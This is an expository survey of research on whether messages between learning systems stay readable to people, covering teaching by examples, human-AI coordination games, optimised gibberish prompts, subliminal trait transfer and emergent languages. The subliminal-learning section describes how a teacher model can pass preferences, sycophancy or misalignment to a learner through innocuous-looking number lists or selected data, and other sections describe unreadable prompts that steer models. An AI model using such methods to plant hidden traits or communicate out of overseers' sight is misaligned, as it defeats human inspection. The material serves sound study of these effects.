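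A program generated both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment shows what a teacher has reason to do but doesn't test whether people do it. The best pair of strategies also requires the human and robot to coordinate perfectly beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a human to coordinate like this, and they left open how two independent actors would arrive at matching strategies.

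### When the robot misjudges the human

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the strategies don't match. They consider four strategies, each built on the one before:

- The literal human, $H_0$, pursues the goal as if nobody were learning from it.
- The literal robot, $R_0$, is the best response to $H_0$.
- The pedagogic human, $H_1$, is the best response to $R_0$ and acts so as to teach it.
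- The pedagogic robot, $R_1$, is the best response to $H_1$ and expects to be taught.

In any common-payoff game, the four pairings then have a fixed order, here from the lowest reward to the highest:

$$U(H_0,R_1)\;\le\;U(H_0,R_0)\;\le\;U(H_1,R_0)\;\le\;U(H_1,R_1)$$

Each step follows from the definition of a best response. The first holds because no robot does better with $H_0$ than $R_0$ does, the second because no human does better with $R_0$ than $H_1$ does, and the third because no robot does better with $H_1$ than $R_1$ does. Milli and Dragan's own theorem gives the same ranking but assumes only that $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, not that $H_1$ is the best response to $R_0$.

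They illustrate the two possible mismatches with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is forbidden, every human walks on the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal human picks grass or pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

Some payoffs make the comparison concrete. Suppose grass is allowed half the time, a correct guess by the robot earns 10, a wrong one costs 10, and asking the human earns 5. When the literal robot sees a human on the pavement, it gives "forbidden" a probability of 2/3. A guess would earn 3.3 on average, so it asks. The pedagogic robot takes the pavement as proof that grass is forbidden. The average rewards are:

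| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 7.5 | 10 |
| Literal human | 6.25 | 5 |

The worst result occurs when the robot sees a signal in a choice that the human didn't mean as one. A designer who doesn't know the human's habits is guaranteed at least 6.25 with the literal robot but only 5 with the pedagogic one. The ranking implies that the literal robot's worst case is never lower than the pedagogic robot's in any game.

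The theorem doesn't guarantee that the literal robot is better on average. With these payoffs, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than a third of humans teach. The choice between them depends on how people behave, which the theorem can't determine.

Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points, across tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points per step, which makes eight possible rules. One group simply earned points. The other also expected a learner to watch, and received a bonus for the learner's later score. The researchers gave the recorded paths to both robots and counted how often each inferred the correct rule.

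The literal robot did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pedagogic robot did with people who were not, as the theorem predicts. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both were with people who were teaching, though not significantly. The pedagogic robot had done better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

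One reason was that people varied, and the teaching model fitted only 70.0% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in this simulation, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

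A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the participants' paths much better, but a robot that used it inferred the rules no better. Milli and Dragan show that this can happen in general, because predicting what someone will do from their goal is a different task from inferring their goal from what they do.

In these experiments the human sends the messages. Someone who inspects machine communication receives them, but the proof works just as well with the roles exchanged. Let $L_0$ be a literal reader, $T_1$ a machine teacher that is the best response to $L_0$, $L_1$ a reader who is the best response to $T_1$, and $T_2$ a teacher that is the best response to $L_1$. Then

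$$U(T_1,L_1)\;\ge\;U(T_1,L_0)\;\ge\;U(T_2,L_0)$$

A teacher trained with a literal learner therefore does at least as well with a learner who expects its style of teaching as with a literal one. A teacher trained with the more sophisticated learner may teach a literal learner poorly. The argument applies to human readers only if they interpret messages as $L_0$ or $L_1$ does.

### Partners who never trained together: *Overcooked*

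Carroll and colleagues used a cooking game in which players can't send messages but still need conventions, such as which way to walk round a counter. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a dish for a shared reward of 20. The researchers compared an agent trained with a frozen model of human players to two kinds of agent trained without human play. One kind learned by playing with itself, which is called self-play, and the other learned by playing within a small population of agents.

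In simulation, the researchers tested the agents with a second model of human play, built from separate games, as a stand-in for a human. Self-play agents scored high with themselves and much lower with the stand-in. An agent trained directly with the stand-in did much better with it, but scored lower than the self-play agents did with each other. This loss is consistent with the basic inequality, because the stand-in was a weaker player and could not improve.

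Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent for all five kitchen layouts. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than the agents trained by self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01).

The analysis left out 41 games. In many of them, the participant seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

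The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen they would go only one way round, and they kept colliding with people who didn't give way. Participants gradually learned these habits and worked around them, which may explain why the gap was smaller with real people than in simulation. A human can partly make up for a partner that does not adapt, at least when its habits are visible on the screen.

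### Other-play

Training with a human model requires human data. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to remove arbitrary conventions without human data. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practising together or agreeing on anything first.

In their simplest example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 point when paired with itself, but two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They do better if both choose the 0.9 lever, which each can single out because it is the only one with a different payoff.

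Other-play finds this solution by relabelling the game at random during training. If $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' strategies, $\phi$ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and $J$ is the reward, it looks for

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\big[J(\pi^{1},\,\phi(\pi^{2}))\big]$$

A strategy that depends on choosing "lever 4" fails when the partner sees that same lever as lever 7. The agents give up 0.1 points so that they can coordinate with strangers who reason the same way.

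The main test was *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. Permuting the colours leaves the rules unchanged, so other-play shows each agent a different permutation. The researchers trained twelve agents with each method and paired every agent with itself and with the other eleven. As an auxiliary task, some agents also predicted whether each of their own cards was playable.

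| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict the differences in the last column. In one failed pairing of self-play agents, the first agent used a hint about a colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card".

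Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Players averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its compatibility with similar machines was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

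Other-play also doesn't prevent some private codes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't disrupt this convention, because every colour means the same thing, but a human who took the hint literally would misunderstand it.

### Later work

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes an other-play agent that scored highly with other AI agents but that humans rated poorly.

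A different approach starts from the literal meaning of a hint. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), a first-level agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint carries little beyond its literal content. Each higher level interprets actions as if they came from the level below, much like the recursion that begins with a literal learner. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) reports how far play at each level goes beyond the literal content of hints. The gap grew from 1.57 percentage points at the first level to 21.68 at the fifth, so conventions return at higher levels even when training starts from literal meanings.

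Hu and colleagues had found that this kind of level-by-level reasoning failed in *Hanabi*. But *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

Researchers found in *Overcooked* that training with varied partners could replace human data. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent as the best response to a population of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. It scored higher with people than a self-play agent or an agent trained with a human model, and people preferred it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, also varied the kitchens. Their agent trained with a frozen population across many generated layouts and earned the highest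 scores with 73 human players in two kitchens not used in its training. Both results favour training with frozen partners, provided they are varied enough that the agent gains little from learning any one partner's quirks.

Language models start with a shared knowledge of human language and customs, which the earlier agents lacked, but it doesn't always help. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a lamp. A correct guess by the partner earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10, but the first player can instead reveal the animal for a safe total of 5. Strangers with no agreed code should take the 5. Instead, Gemini 3 Pro used the lamp to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each model justified its choice in its written reasoning as the usual or natural one. When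 both received a short written rule against arbitrary conventions, they chose the safe option.

Newer models do much better when they can test and revise their strategies. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) had models write programs to play cooperative games with unknown partners. In one kitchen from a newer version of *Overcooked*, self-play agents averaged 154 points when paired with themselves and −55 when paired with separately trained agents. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 138 and 137, respectively.

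In the *Hanabi* results, the agents' scores depended heavily on their partners. The researchers tested agents with bots trained on records of human games and with a bot that follows written conventions popular among human players. They scored a game as zero if the players lost all their lives.

| Agent | With separately trained agents of the same kind | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows written conventions |
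|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

Agents trained with off-belief learning scored best with each other and almost failed with the last bot. After Claude Fable 5.1 read the conventions, its score with that bot rose to nearly 21.05, the bot's score with a copy of itself. Partners can therefore agree explicitly on a code in ordinary language instead of training together, and this leaves a document that a human can read. However, all these partners were bots, and Chirra and colleagues caution against treating the scores as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

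They also asked the models to write programs that would score as high as possible when playing with copies of themselves. More capable models reached higher scores, but the gap between playing with copies and playing with strangers grew. The same models had written the most compatible programs when asked to work with strangers, so greater capability improved whichever kind of coordination the objective rewarded.

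## Experiments on teaching by examples

According to the theory, if a learner trains on ordinary examples and then stays fixed, its teacher should end up sending examples that people understand. Milli and colleagues tested this with four kinds of concept, the simplest of which was rectangles. In each task they compared a best-response teacher with a jointly trained one and with examples drawn at random.

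Both agents were recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, so the learner could combine several examples into one guess and the teacher could choose its second example based on the effect of the first. The teacher output numbers directly when the examples were points or lengths, and picked from a set when they were pictures. The researchers trained the choice of picture with Gumbel-Softmax, a standard continuous approximation.

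### Four kinds of concept

In the rectangle game, the best-response teacher settled near opposite corners, and its points lay much closer to them than random points did.

Other concepts have subtypes, as lamps include desk lamps and floor lamps. Milli and colleagues turned this into a task about lines of different lengths. A concept is a pair of typical lengths, or modes, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, each between 0 and 20. Ordinary examples come from two bell curves of equal weight centred on the modes:

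$$p(e\mid c)=\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(\mu_1,1)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal N(\mu_2,1)$$

The learner had to estimate both modes, and the loss was the sum of the squared errors. It first trained on five random lines per concept, and the teacher then had two lines to convey the concept. Two random lines come from the same bell curve half the time, in which case they give almost no information about the other. The best-response teacher showed one line near each mode. The jointly trained teacher's lines were further from the modes and had no obvious interpretation.

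The boolean task used small pictures that varied in size (three values), colour (three), shape (two) and border (two), which makes 36 kinds of picture. A concept fixes between one and three of these properties. "Red circle", for example, includes red circles of any size, with or without a border. A person teaching "red" would probably choose two red pictures that differ in everything else, since the learner can then rule out the other properties. The best-response teacher did this, choosing a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one.

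Across all the boolean concepts, 87% of the best-response teacher's pairs had only the required properties in common, compared with 36% of random pairs and 0% of the jointly trained teacher's pairs. Random pairs often share other properties by accident. For instance, two random red pictures differ in all three of size, shape and border only one time in six. A private code can use pictures that don't belong to the concept, so it would produce pairs that fit this strategy only by chance.

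For hierarchical concepts, the researchers used three branches of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into nested categories. The branches were apes (16 concepts), parrots (19) and felines (57). The teacher could show only photographs from the lowest categories, such as "orangutan" or "siamang", even when the concept was "ape". A network already trained on ImageNet converted each photograph into 2,048 numbers for the learner.

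The loss here was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the correct concept. It is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. A sensible way to teach "ape" is to show an orangutan and a siamang, because "ape" is the smallest category that contains both. The best-response teacher always followed this strategy on the higher-level concepts. The jointly trained teacher followed it at most 20% of the time, less often than randomly chosen photographs matched it.

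The results are consistent across the four tasks, although the researchers chose the "intuitive" strategies themselves. In each task, the strategy they chose is also about the best one for a literal learner, so a high score mainly shows that the teacher solved its optimisation problem and doesn't show whether people learn from its examples.

### Tests with people

Milli and colleagues tested people on the lines and the boolean pictures. For the lines, they recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of ten concepts, half saw two random lines and half saw two lines from the best-response teacher. Everyone then rated five test lines from 1 to 5 for how likely each was to belong to the concept. An answer counted as correct only if both likely lines scored above 3 and all three unlikely ones scored 3 or below. Random ratings would meet this standard about 3.5% of the time.

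People taught by the network were correct 18% of the time, against 8% for those who saw random lines (p < 0.001). Individual scores varied widely. The best participant in the taught group got 70% right, compared with 20% for the best in the other group.

The boolean test had 80 participants, again in two equal groups. After seeing two pictures that fitted a concept, they judged whether each of four new pictures also fitted it. Two of the four always did, so guessing would give 50%. The taught group scored 76% and the random group 71% (p < 0.001).

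The scores were low partly because people brought their own expectations. Many seemed to think the lines belonged to a single group, so they rated a length halfway between the two examples as very likely. The frozen learner, which treated every concept as having two modes, ruled that length out when given the same pair of lines. In the boolean task, people gave too much weight to colour. The teacher had adapted to a learner that differed from people in both respects.

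Neither test included the jointly trained teacher. Both compared the best-response teacher with random examples, which are true examples of the concept and so already readable to some degree. The tests therefore show that the best-response teacher chose more helpful examples than chance would, but they don't measure how much worse people would have done with the jointly trained teacher's private code. People would probably have done much worse, because that code rarely matched the intuitive strategies.

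### Why the learner had to stay fixed

Random examples gave the learner sensible habits, but these did not survive when joint training followed, as Milli and colleagues report in a footnote.

The rectangle game suggests why. If the learner is frozen and the teacher moves a point outside the rectangle, the learner's guess stretches to include the point, the loss rises, and training moves the teacher's weights back. Under joint training, the same loss also changes the learner, which can learn to allow for the stray point. The random examples have stopped by then, so nothing rewards the learner for keeping its earlier interpretation. The footnote gives no figures and doesn't say how quickly the good start disappears.

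Extra best-response rounds did not improve results either, perhaps because examples at opposite corners already work well both for learners that take them literally and for learners that treat them as chosen to help. Retraining a learner on the teacher's examples should therefore not change how it interprets them very much.

These teachers also had little opportunity to send anything strange. The rectangle teacher controlled two coordinates per point, the boolean teacher chose from 36 kinds of picture, and the hierarchical teacher chose from real photographs. Later experiments and some earlier ones optimised much richer messages for a frozen network, and those messages were often unreadable.

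### Training images made for one network

In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) asked how few images could replace a large training set. Their learner is an untrained image classifier, and the message is a small set of labelled artificial images on which it takes a few training steps. They adjusted the pixels directly, without a teacher network, so that the classifier would do as well as possible on real images after those steps.

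For a single step, let $\theta_0$ be the classifier's starting weights, $\tilde x$ the artificial images, $x$ the real training images, $\tilde\eta$ the step size and $\ell$ the average loss. The classifier moves to

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\tilde\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_0}\,\ell(\tilde x,\theta_0),$$

and the researchers look for the $\tilde x$ and $\tilde\eta$ that make $\ell(x,\theta_1)$ as small as possible. This is a form of best-response training. The learner changes when it receives the message, but its starting point and its way of learning stay the same throughout the search, so it cannot adapt to the teacher's code.

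On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, training on ten artificial images (one per digit) raised a classifier's accuracy from 12.90% to 93.76%. Training on all the real digits reaches about 99%. The artificial images often looked like random noise because, Wang and colleagues explain, they encode the classifier's particular starting weights as well as the digits.

A linear model makes the dependence on the starting weights visible. Suppose that the learner has two weights, starts at $\theta_0=(3,1)$ and should end at $(1,2)$. An example consists of an input $d$ and a target $t$, and with a step size of 1 the learner moves to

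$$\theta_1=\theta_0-d\,(d\cdot\theta_0-t).$$

The input $d=(-2,1)$ with target $t=-4$ takes the learner to the goal in one step. Since $d\cdot\theta_0=-5$, the error is $-5-(-4)=-1$, and the learner moves by $(-2,1)$ to $(1,2)$. But this input is the difference between the learner's starting point and the goal. The same example moves a learner that starts at $(0,0)$ to $(8,-4)$, further from the goal than before.

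Wang and colleagues proved that if such a model has $D$ weights and takes one step, a message needs at least $D$ examples to work for every starting point, because the examples have to cancel the effect of the starting weights. A message for one known learner can be much shorter because the teacher can use facts about that learner.

The researchers then looked for images that work on average over many random starting points. These images showed recognisable features of their categories, such as the outline of a ship, but learners trained on them were less accurate. The table gives the accuracy after training on 100 images, ten per category, for MNIST and for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

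| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, made for one fixed start | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| Artificial, made for random starts | 79.5% | 36.8% |
| Real, chosen at random | 68.6% | 21.3% |

On both sets, accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points when the starting point was no longer known, but training on the images still worked better than training on the same number of real ones. Wang and colleagues judged the images by eye and ran no tests with people.

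In the theory's terms, a classifier with random weights is like a learner trained on lanterns hung at random. The classifier is fixed, but it has no sensible interpretation for the teacher to exploit. A network that has already learned from human material should work better as the learner.

### Prompts for a frozen language model

Researchers often keep a language model's weights fixed and search for a prompt, an input text that gets the model to do a task. The search procedure is the teacher, the prompt is the message, and the frozen model, which was trained on a great deal of human text, is the learner. If freezing such a learner were enough to make the messages readable to humans, the best prompts would look like instructions.

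Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, used reinforcement learning to search for prompts. A small trainable network chose a prompt of two or five tokens (words or pieces of words) and was rewarded for how well the frozen model then performed. On SST-2, a test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the five-token prompts reached 92.5% accuracy, against 82.8% for a prompt written by a person. But the prompts were mostly gibberish. One that made a model change the sentiment of a sentence was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

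They also tried allowing only fluent prompts, which lowered perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, from about 254,000 to 82. One of the resulting prompts, for making sentences more positive, was "I love my life (". It did the task much worse, and its score for preserving the original sentence's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. A person reading this prompt would not guess that it was an instruction to rewrite something, so even the fluent prompts were not fully readable.

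Factual questions produce similar oddities. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that putting "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the name of a place led a language model to give the correct continent more often than "belongs to the continent of" did.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) started from an ordinary prompt rather than a task, and searched for another prompt with the same effect. It compared a candidate prompt $p$ with the original $p^*$ by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $P(\cdot\mid p^*)$ and $P(\cdot\mid p)$, the model's probability distributions over answers to each prompt. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The search often found unintelligible prompts that were closer to the original by this measure than a readable reconstruction by GPT-4.

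The gibberish can also work on models other than the one it was found with. Evil twins worked on various other models, both open and proprietary. Deng and colleagues' prompts also kept much of their effect on other models, and those found with small models sometimes worked better on larger ones. So a message that works on several models may still be unreadable to people.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that these prompts consist mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are rare in the training data. A small set of the model's activations was enough to distinguish the prompts from natural text. The model learned to respond as people would expect to the kind of text people write, but the search can produce prompts unlike that text.

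Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, put the problem in terms of probability. The usual search takes an answer $a$ and looks for the prompt $q$ that makes it most likely:

$$\min_q\;\big[-\log P(a\mid q)\big]$$

Nothing in this expression depends on whether anyone would write $q$. Their remedy is to add the probability of the prompt itself as a piece of language:

$$\min_q\;\big[-\log P(a\mid q)-\log P(q)\big]$$

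Suppose a string of gibberish gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and an ordinary question gives it 0.6. The first search picks the gibberish. If the question is a million times more probable as text, the second search picks the question, since the gibberish makes the right answer only 1.5 times more likely.

They tested this on 371 question-answer pairs with a small Llama model. Their method starts from a plausible question, proposes random word changes, and accepts or rejects each one in a way that favours both terms of the objective. It produced the most fluent prompts, though the model was slightly less confident in the answer than with the original questions. Gradient-guided searches produced noticeably less fluent prompts, even when their objective included a fluency term. The better result therefore came partly from starting with a fluent question and changing it in small steps.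 A language model measured the fluency, and no people took part.

In this experiment the learner was no different from before. The restriction on the teacher's messages made the prompts more readable.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Messages can also carry something that people miss when nobody has optimised them. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual set-up:

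1. The researchers give a language model an instruction such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and they discard any reply that contains something other than numbers.
3. A learner that started as the same model trains on the lists. It never sees the instruction about owls.
4. The researchers ask the learner for its favourite animal.

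The learner often names owls, although the lists look random to a person and the teacher has received no reward for influencing anyone. The teacher does not learn, so this is neither joint training nor best-response training. The result is relevant to readability because it shows that a message can affect a machine in a way that no human reader would predict, even when no one has searched for such a message.

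Researchers have disagreed about how reliably this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction with a limited number of independent directions, called its rank. They found the strongest effect at middling ranks and none when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on context. One learner, trained under a system prompt (a standing instruction) that named ChatGPT, later mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt but in only 0.9% under a prompt that named Qwen. An untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%.

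Feng and colleagues showed that the conclusion about LoRA was wrong. The best step size depends on the rank, and when they tuned it separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 learner named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a learner with all its weights trained.

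Other restrictions had the same effect as a low rank. A high-rank learner also picked up the preference when large weight changes were penalized or when it trained on more distinct lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that a learner with little freedom has to match the data in a simple way, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be one. Developers therefore cannot assume that limiting how much a learner can change will keep hidden traits out.

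Nief and colleagues did not find the effect with Llama 3.1, and some animals never transferred. With number lists, the effect is strongest when teacher and learner start from the same model, although Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. The distilled images similarly depended on the classifier's starting weights.

A related method brings the problem closer to the experiments of Milli and colleagues, in which the teacher selects from existing examples. Logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also studied, starts from a collection of ordinary prompts, each with a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected one $r^-$. It scores each item by how much an instruction $s$, such as one to love owls, shifts the teacher $\pi$ towards the preferred response to the prompt $p$:

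$$w=\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)}-\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}$$

If the preferred response is normally twice as probable as the rejected one and three times as probable under the instruction, then $w=\log 3-\log 2\approx 0.41$. The method keeps the highest-scoring items and trains the learner on them.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) applied this method to a real collection of preferences. The selected items made learners sycophantic or misaligned, even when the learners started from a different model than the one used for scoring. Each item looks like an ordinary exchange to a human reader, because the trait comes from which items the teacher chose. Restricting a teacher to genuine examples, as in the hierarchical task, therefore doesn't guarantee that people can see everything the examples convey.

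The information is still in the data, and it may be possible to put it into words. Hu and colleagues point out that the number lists are more probable under the instruction that produced them than under any other, so in theory one could identify the instruction from the lists. To find it, they froze the original model and searched for the system prompt that made the lists most probable.

Their method, SALVE, optimises 128 vectors that take the place of a prompt. It then asks the same model to repeat its prompt in words, and builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predict the lists. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs across four animals. Given the recovered prompt, the model stated the corresponding preference 88% of the time on average.

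In the same search, methods that swap tokens according to gradients found prompts that predicted the lists better than the default prompt did, but the prompts were gibberish, and none named the animal in 20 runs. The SALVE prompts were readable and predicted the lists better than the gibberish did, with an average loss of 0.437, against 0.452 for the best gibberish. The true instruction had a loss of 0.410.

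By contrast, fluency lowered the performance of Deng and colleagues' prompts. The results may differ because an English instruction had produced the number lists, which guaranteed that a near-perfect readable solution existed. Many tasks have no such guarantee. Even when a readable message is the best one for a frozen learner, a search can miss it and stop at gibberish.

### What the fixed learner has to be like

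For a readable message, it is not enough that the learner stays fixed, or that it agrees with people about ordinary examples. It has to interpret messages as people do wherever the teacher's search can reach. If $\mathcal M$ is the set of messages that the search can find and $P_S(c\mid m)$ is the probability the frozen learner $S$ gives to concept $c$ after message $m$, then a best-response teacher sends

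$$m^{*}(c)=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal M}\,P_S(c\mid m).$$

People understand the teacher only if they too take $m^{*}(c)$ to mean $c$. Average agreement between people and the learner predicts this poorly. Suppose they interpret 999 of every 1,000 messages the same way, and the teacher searches through a million messages. People will interpret about 1,000 of those differently from the learner. If the learner responds to one of them more strongly than to any message people can read, the teacher will send it.

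The rectangle and boolean tasks came close to meeting the condition because $\mathcal M$ was small. With a larger $\mathcal M$, the learner has to do more. Image and sound classifiers show how far ordinary training falls short, because researchers can freeze the network and search over every possible input.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, recorded a network's activity at one layer in response to a natural image, then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity. The network gave both images the same label. People then sorted the generated images into 16 categories, where chance accuracy was 6%. They did well when the activity was matched at an early layer, but their accuracy fell close to chance for the last layers. This happened with all ten standard image networks.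 Speech networks gave similar results, and many of the matched sounds resembled noise.

One remedy is adversarial training. A standard network can change its answer after an alteration to the image that people cannot see. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image $x$ with label $y$, and teaches the network to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

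The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change too small to matter to people. In effect, an opponent searches near each training image for inputs that the network treats differently than people do, and training removes those differences.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared networks with and without adversarial training. They altered one image until the network represented it almost exactly as it did a second image. The altered image still looked like the first one when they used a standard network, but came to resemble the second when they used an adversarially trained network. The benefit extended to changes much larger than the tiny ones used in training, and to images from categories the network had never seen.

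Engstrom and colleagues relied on visual inspection. Feather and colleagues confirmed the benefit by testing people, who recognised significantly more of the images made for adversarially trained networks. Training with random changes of the same size didn't help, so the search for damaging changes seems to matter. But people still failed to recognise many of the images matched at late layers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness was not significantly correlated with how recognisable the images were (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099).

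Feather and colleagues also found that people tended to recognise an image made for one network if other networks recognised it too. Much of what makes such images unreadable is therefore specific to one network. This supports using varied learners, as with Wang and colleagues' random starting weights or the varied partners in *Overcooked*. Variety has limits, though, because similar learners can share interpretations that people don't, as shown by the gibberish prompts that work on many language models.

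More recent classifiers still fail on pictures found by a search that targets them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the best adversarially trained image classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. They searched only among the outputs of an image generator trained on real photographs, which kept the pictures from turning into noise. For each of the 1,008 pictures, ten people chose between the two classifiers' labels.

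On pictures made so that two classifiers would label them differently, each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because each person had to pick one of the two labels. But none of the four consistently matched people's choices, even though people largely agreed with one another.

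Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer comparison because they played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A teacher searching such pictures for one that a particular classifier would label confidently could still choose one that most people would label differently.

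## Experiments with agents that invent a code from nothing

The frozen networks in those experiments had learned about pictures or text before any teacher sent them a message. In other experiments, the messages are made of symbols that have no meaning at the start, and the teacher and learner have to work out how to use them by playing together. Researchers call the result an emergent language, and many of them hope to build agents that can talk with people. But Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) note in *Emergent Language*, a review of 181 publications, that encouraging agents to communicate does not automatically produce anything like a human language.

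### How a symbol acquires a use

The smallest version of the game has two objects and two symbols, A and B. Let $p$ be the probability that the teacher uses A for the first object and B for the second, instead of the other way round, and $q$ the probability that the learner reads them that way. The average reward is

$$U=pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

Reinforcement learning moves each probability in the direction that raises the reward. The slope of the expected reward is $2q-1$ with respect to $p$ and $2p-1$ with respect to $q$. At the start both agents guess, so $p=q=\tfrac12$ and both slopes are zero. But training uses random samples of play, so chance soon moves the probabilities away from one half. If $p$ drifts to 0.6, the slope for $q$ becomes +0.2 and $q$ rises. Once $q$ is above one half, $p$ rises too, and both end at 1. If $p$ drifts to 0.4 instead, both end at 0, which is the opposite code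 and earns the same reward.

With more symbols, the early rounds help to decide which of the many perfect codes the pair reaches.

### Symbols that seemed to name objects

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), two agents played a referential game with photographs. The photographs showed 463 everyday concepts, such as cats and cars, with 100 photographs of each. In every round both agents saw photographs of two different concepts, and the teacher signalled which concept was the target with a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The learner saw the photographs in random order, so a symbol could not mean "left" or "right". A network trained on ImageNet had already converted the photographs into numbers, so only the symbols started without meaning.

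Every teacher-learner pair succeeded in at least 99% of test rounds. A teacher network designed to compare the two pictures feature by feature used up to 58 of the 100 symbols, while a more generic one used only two.

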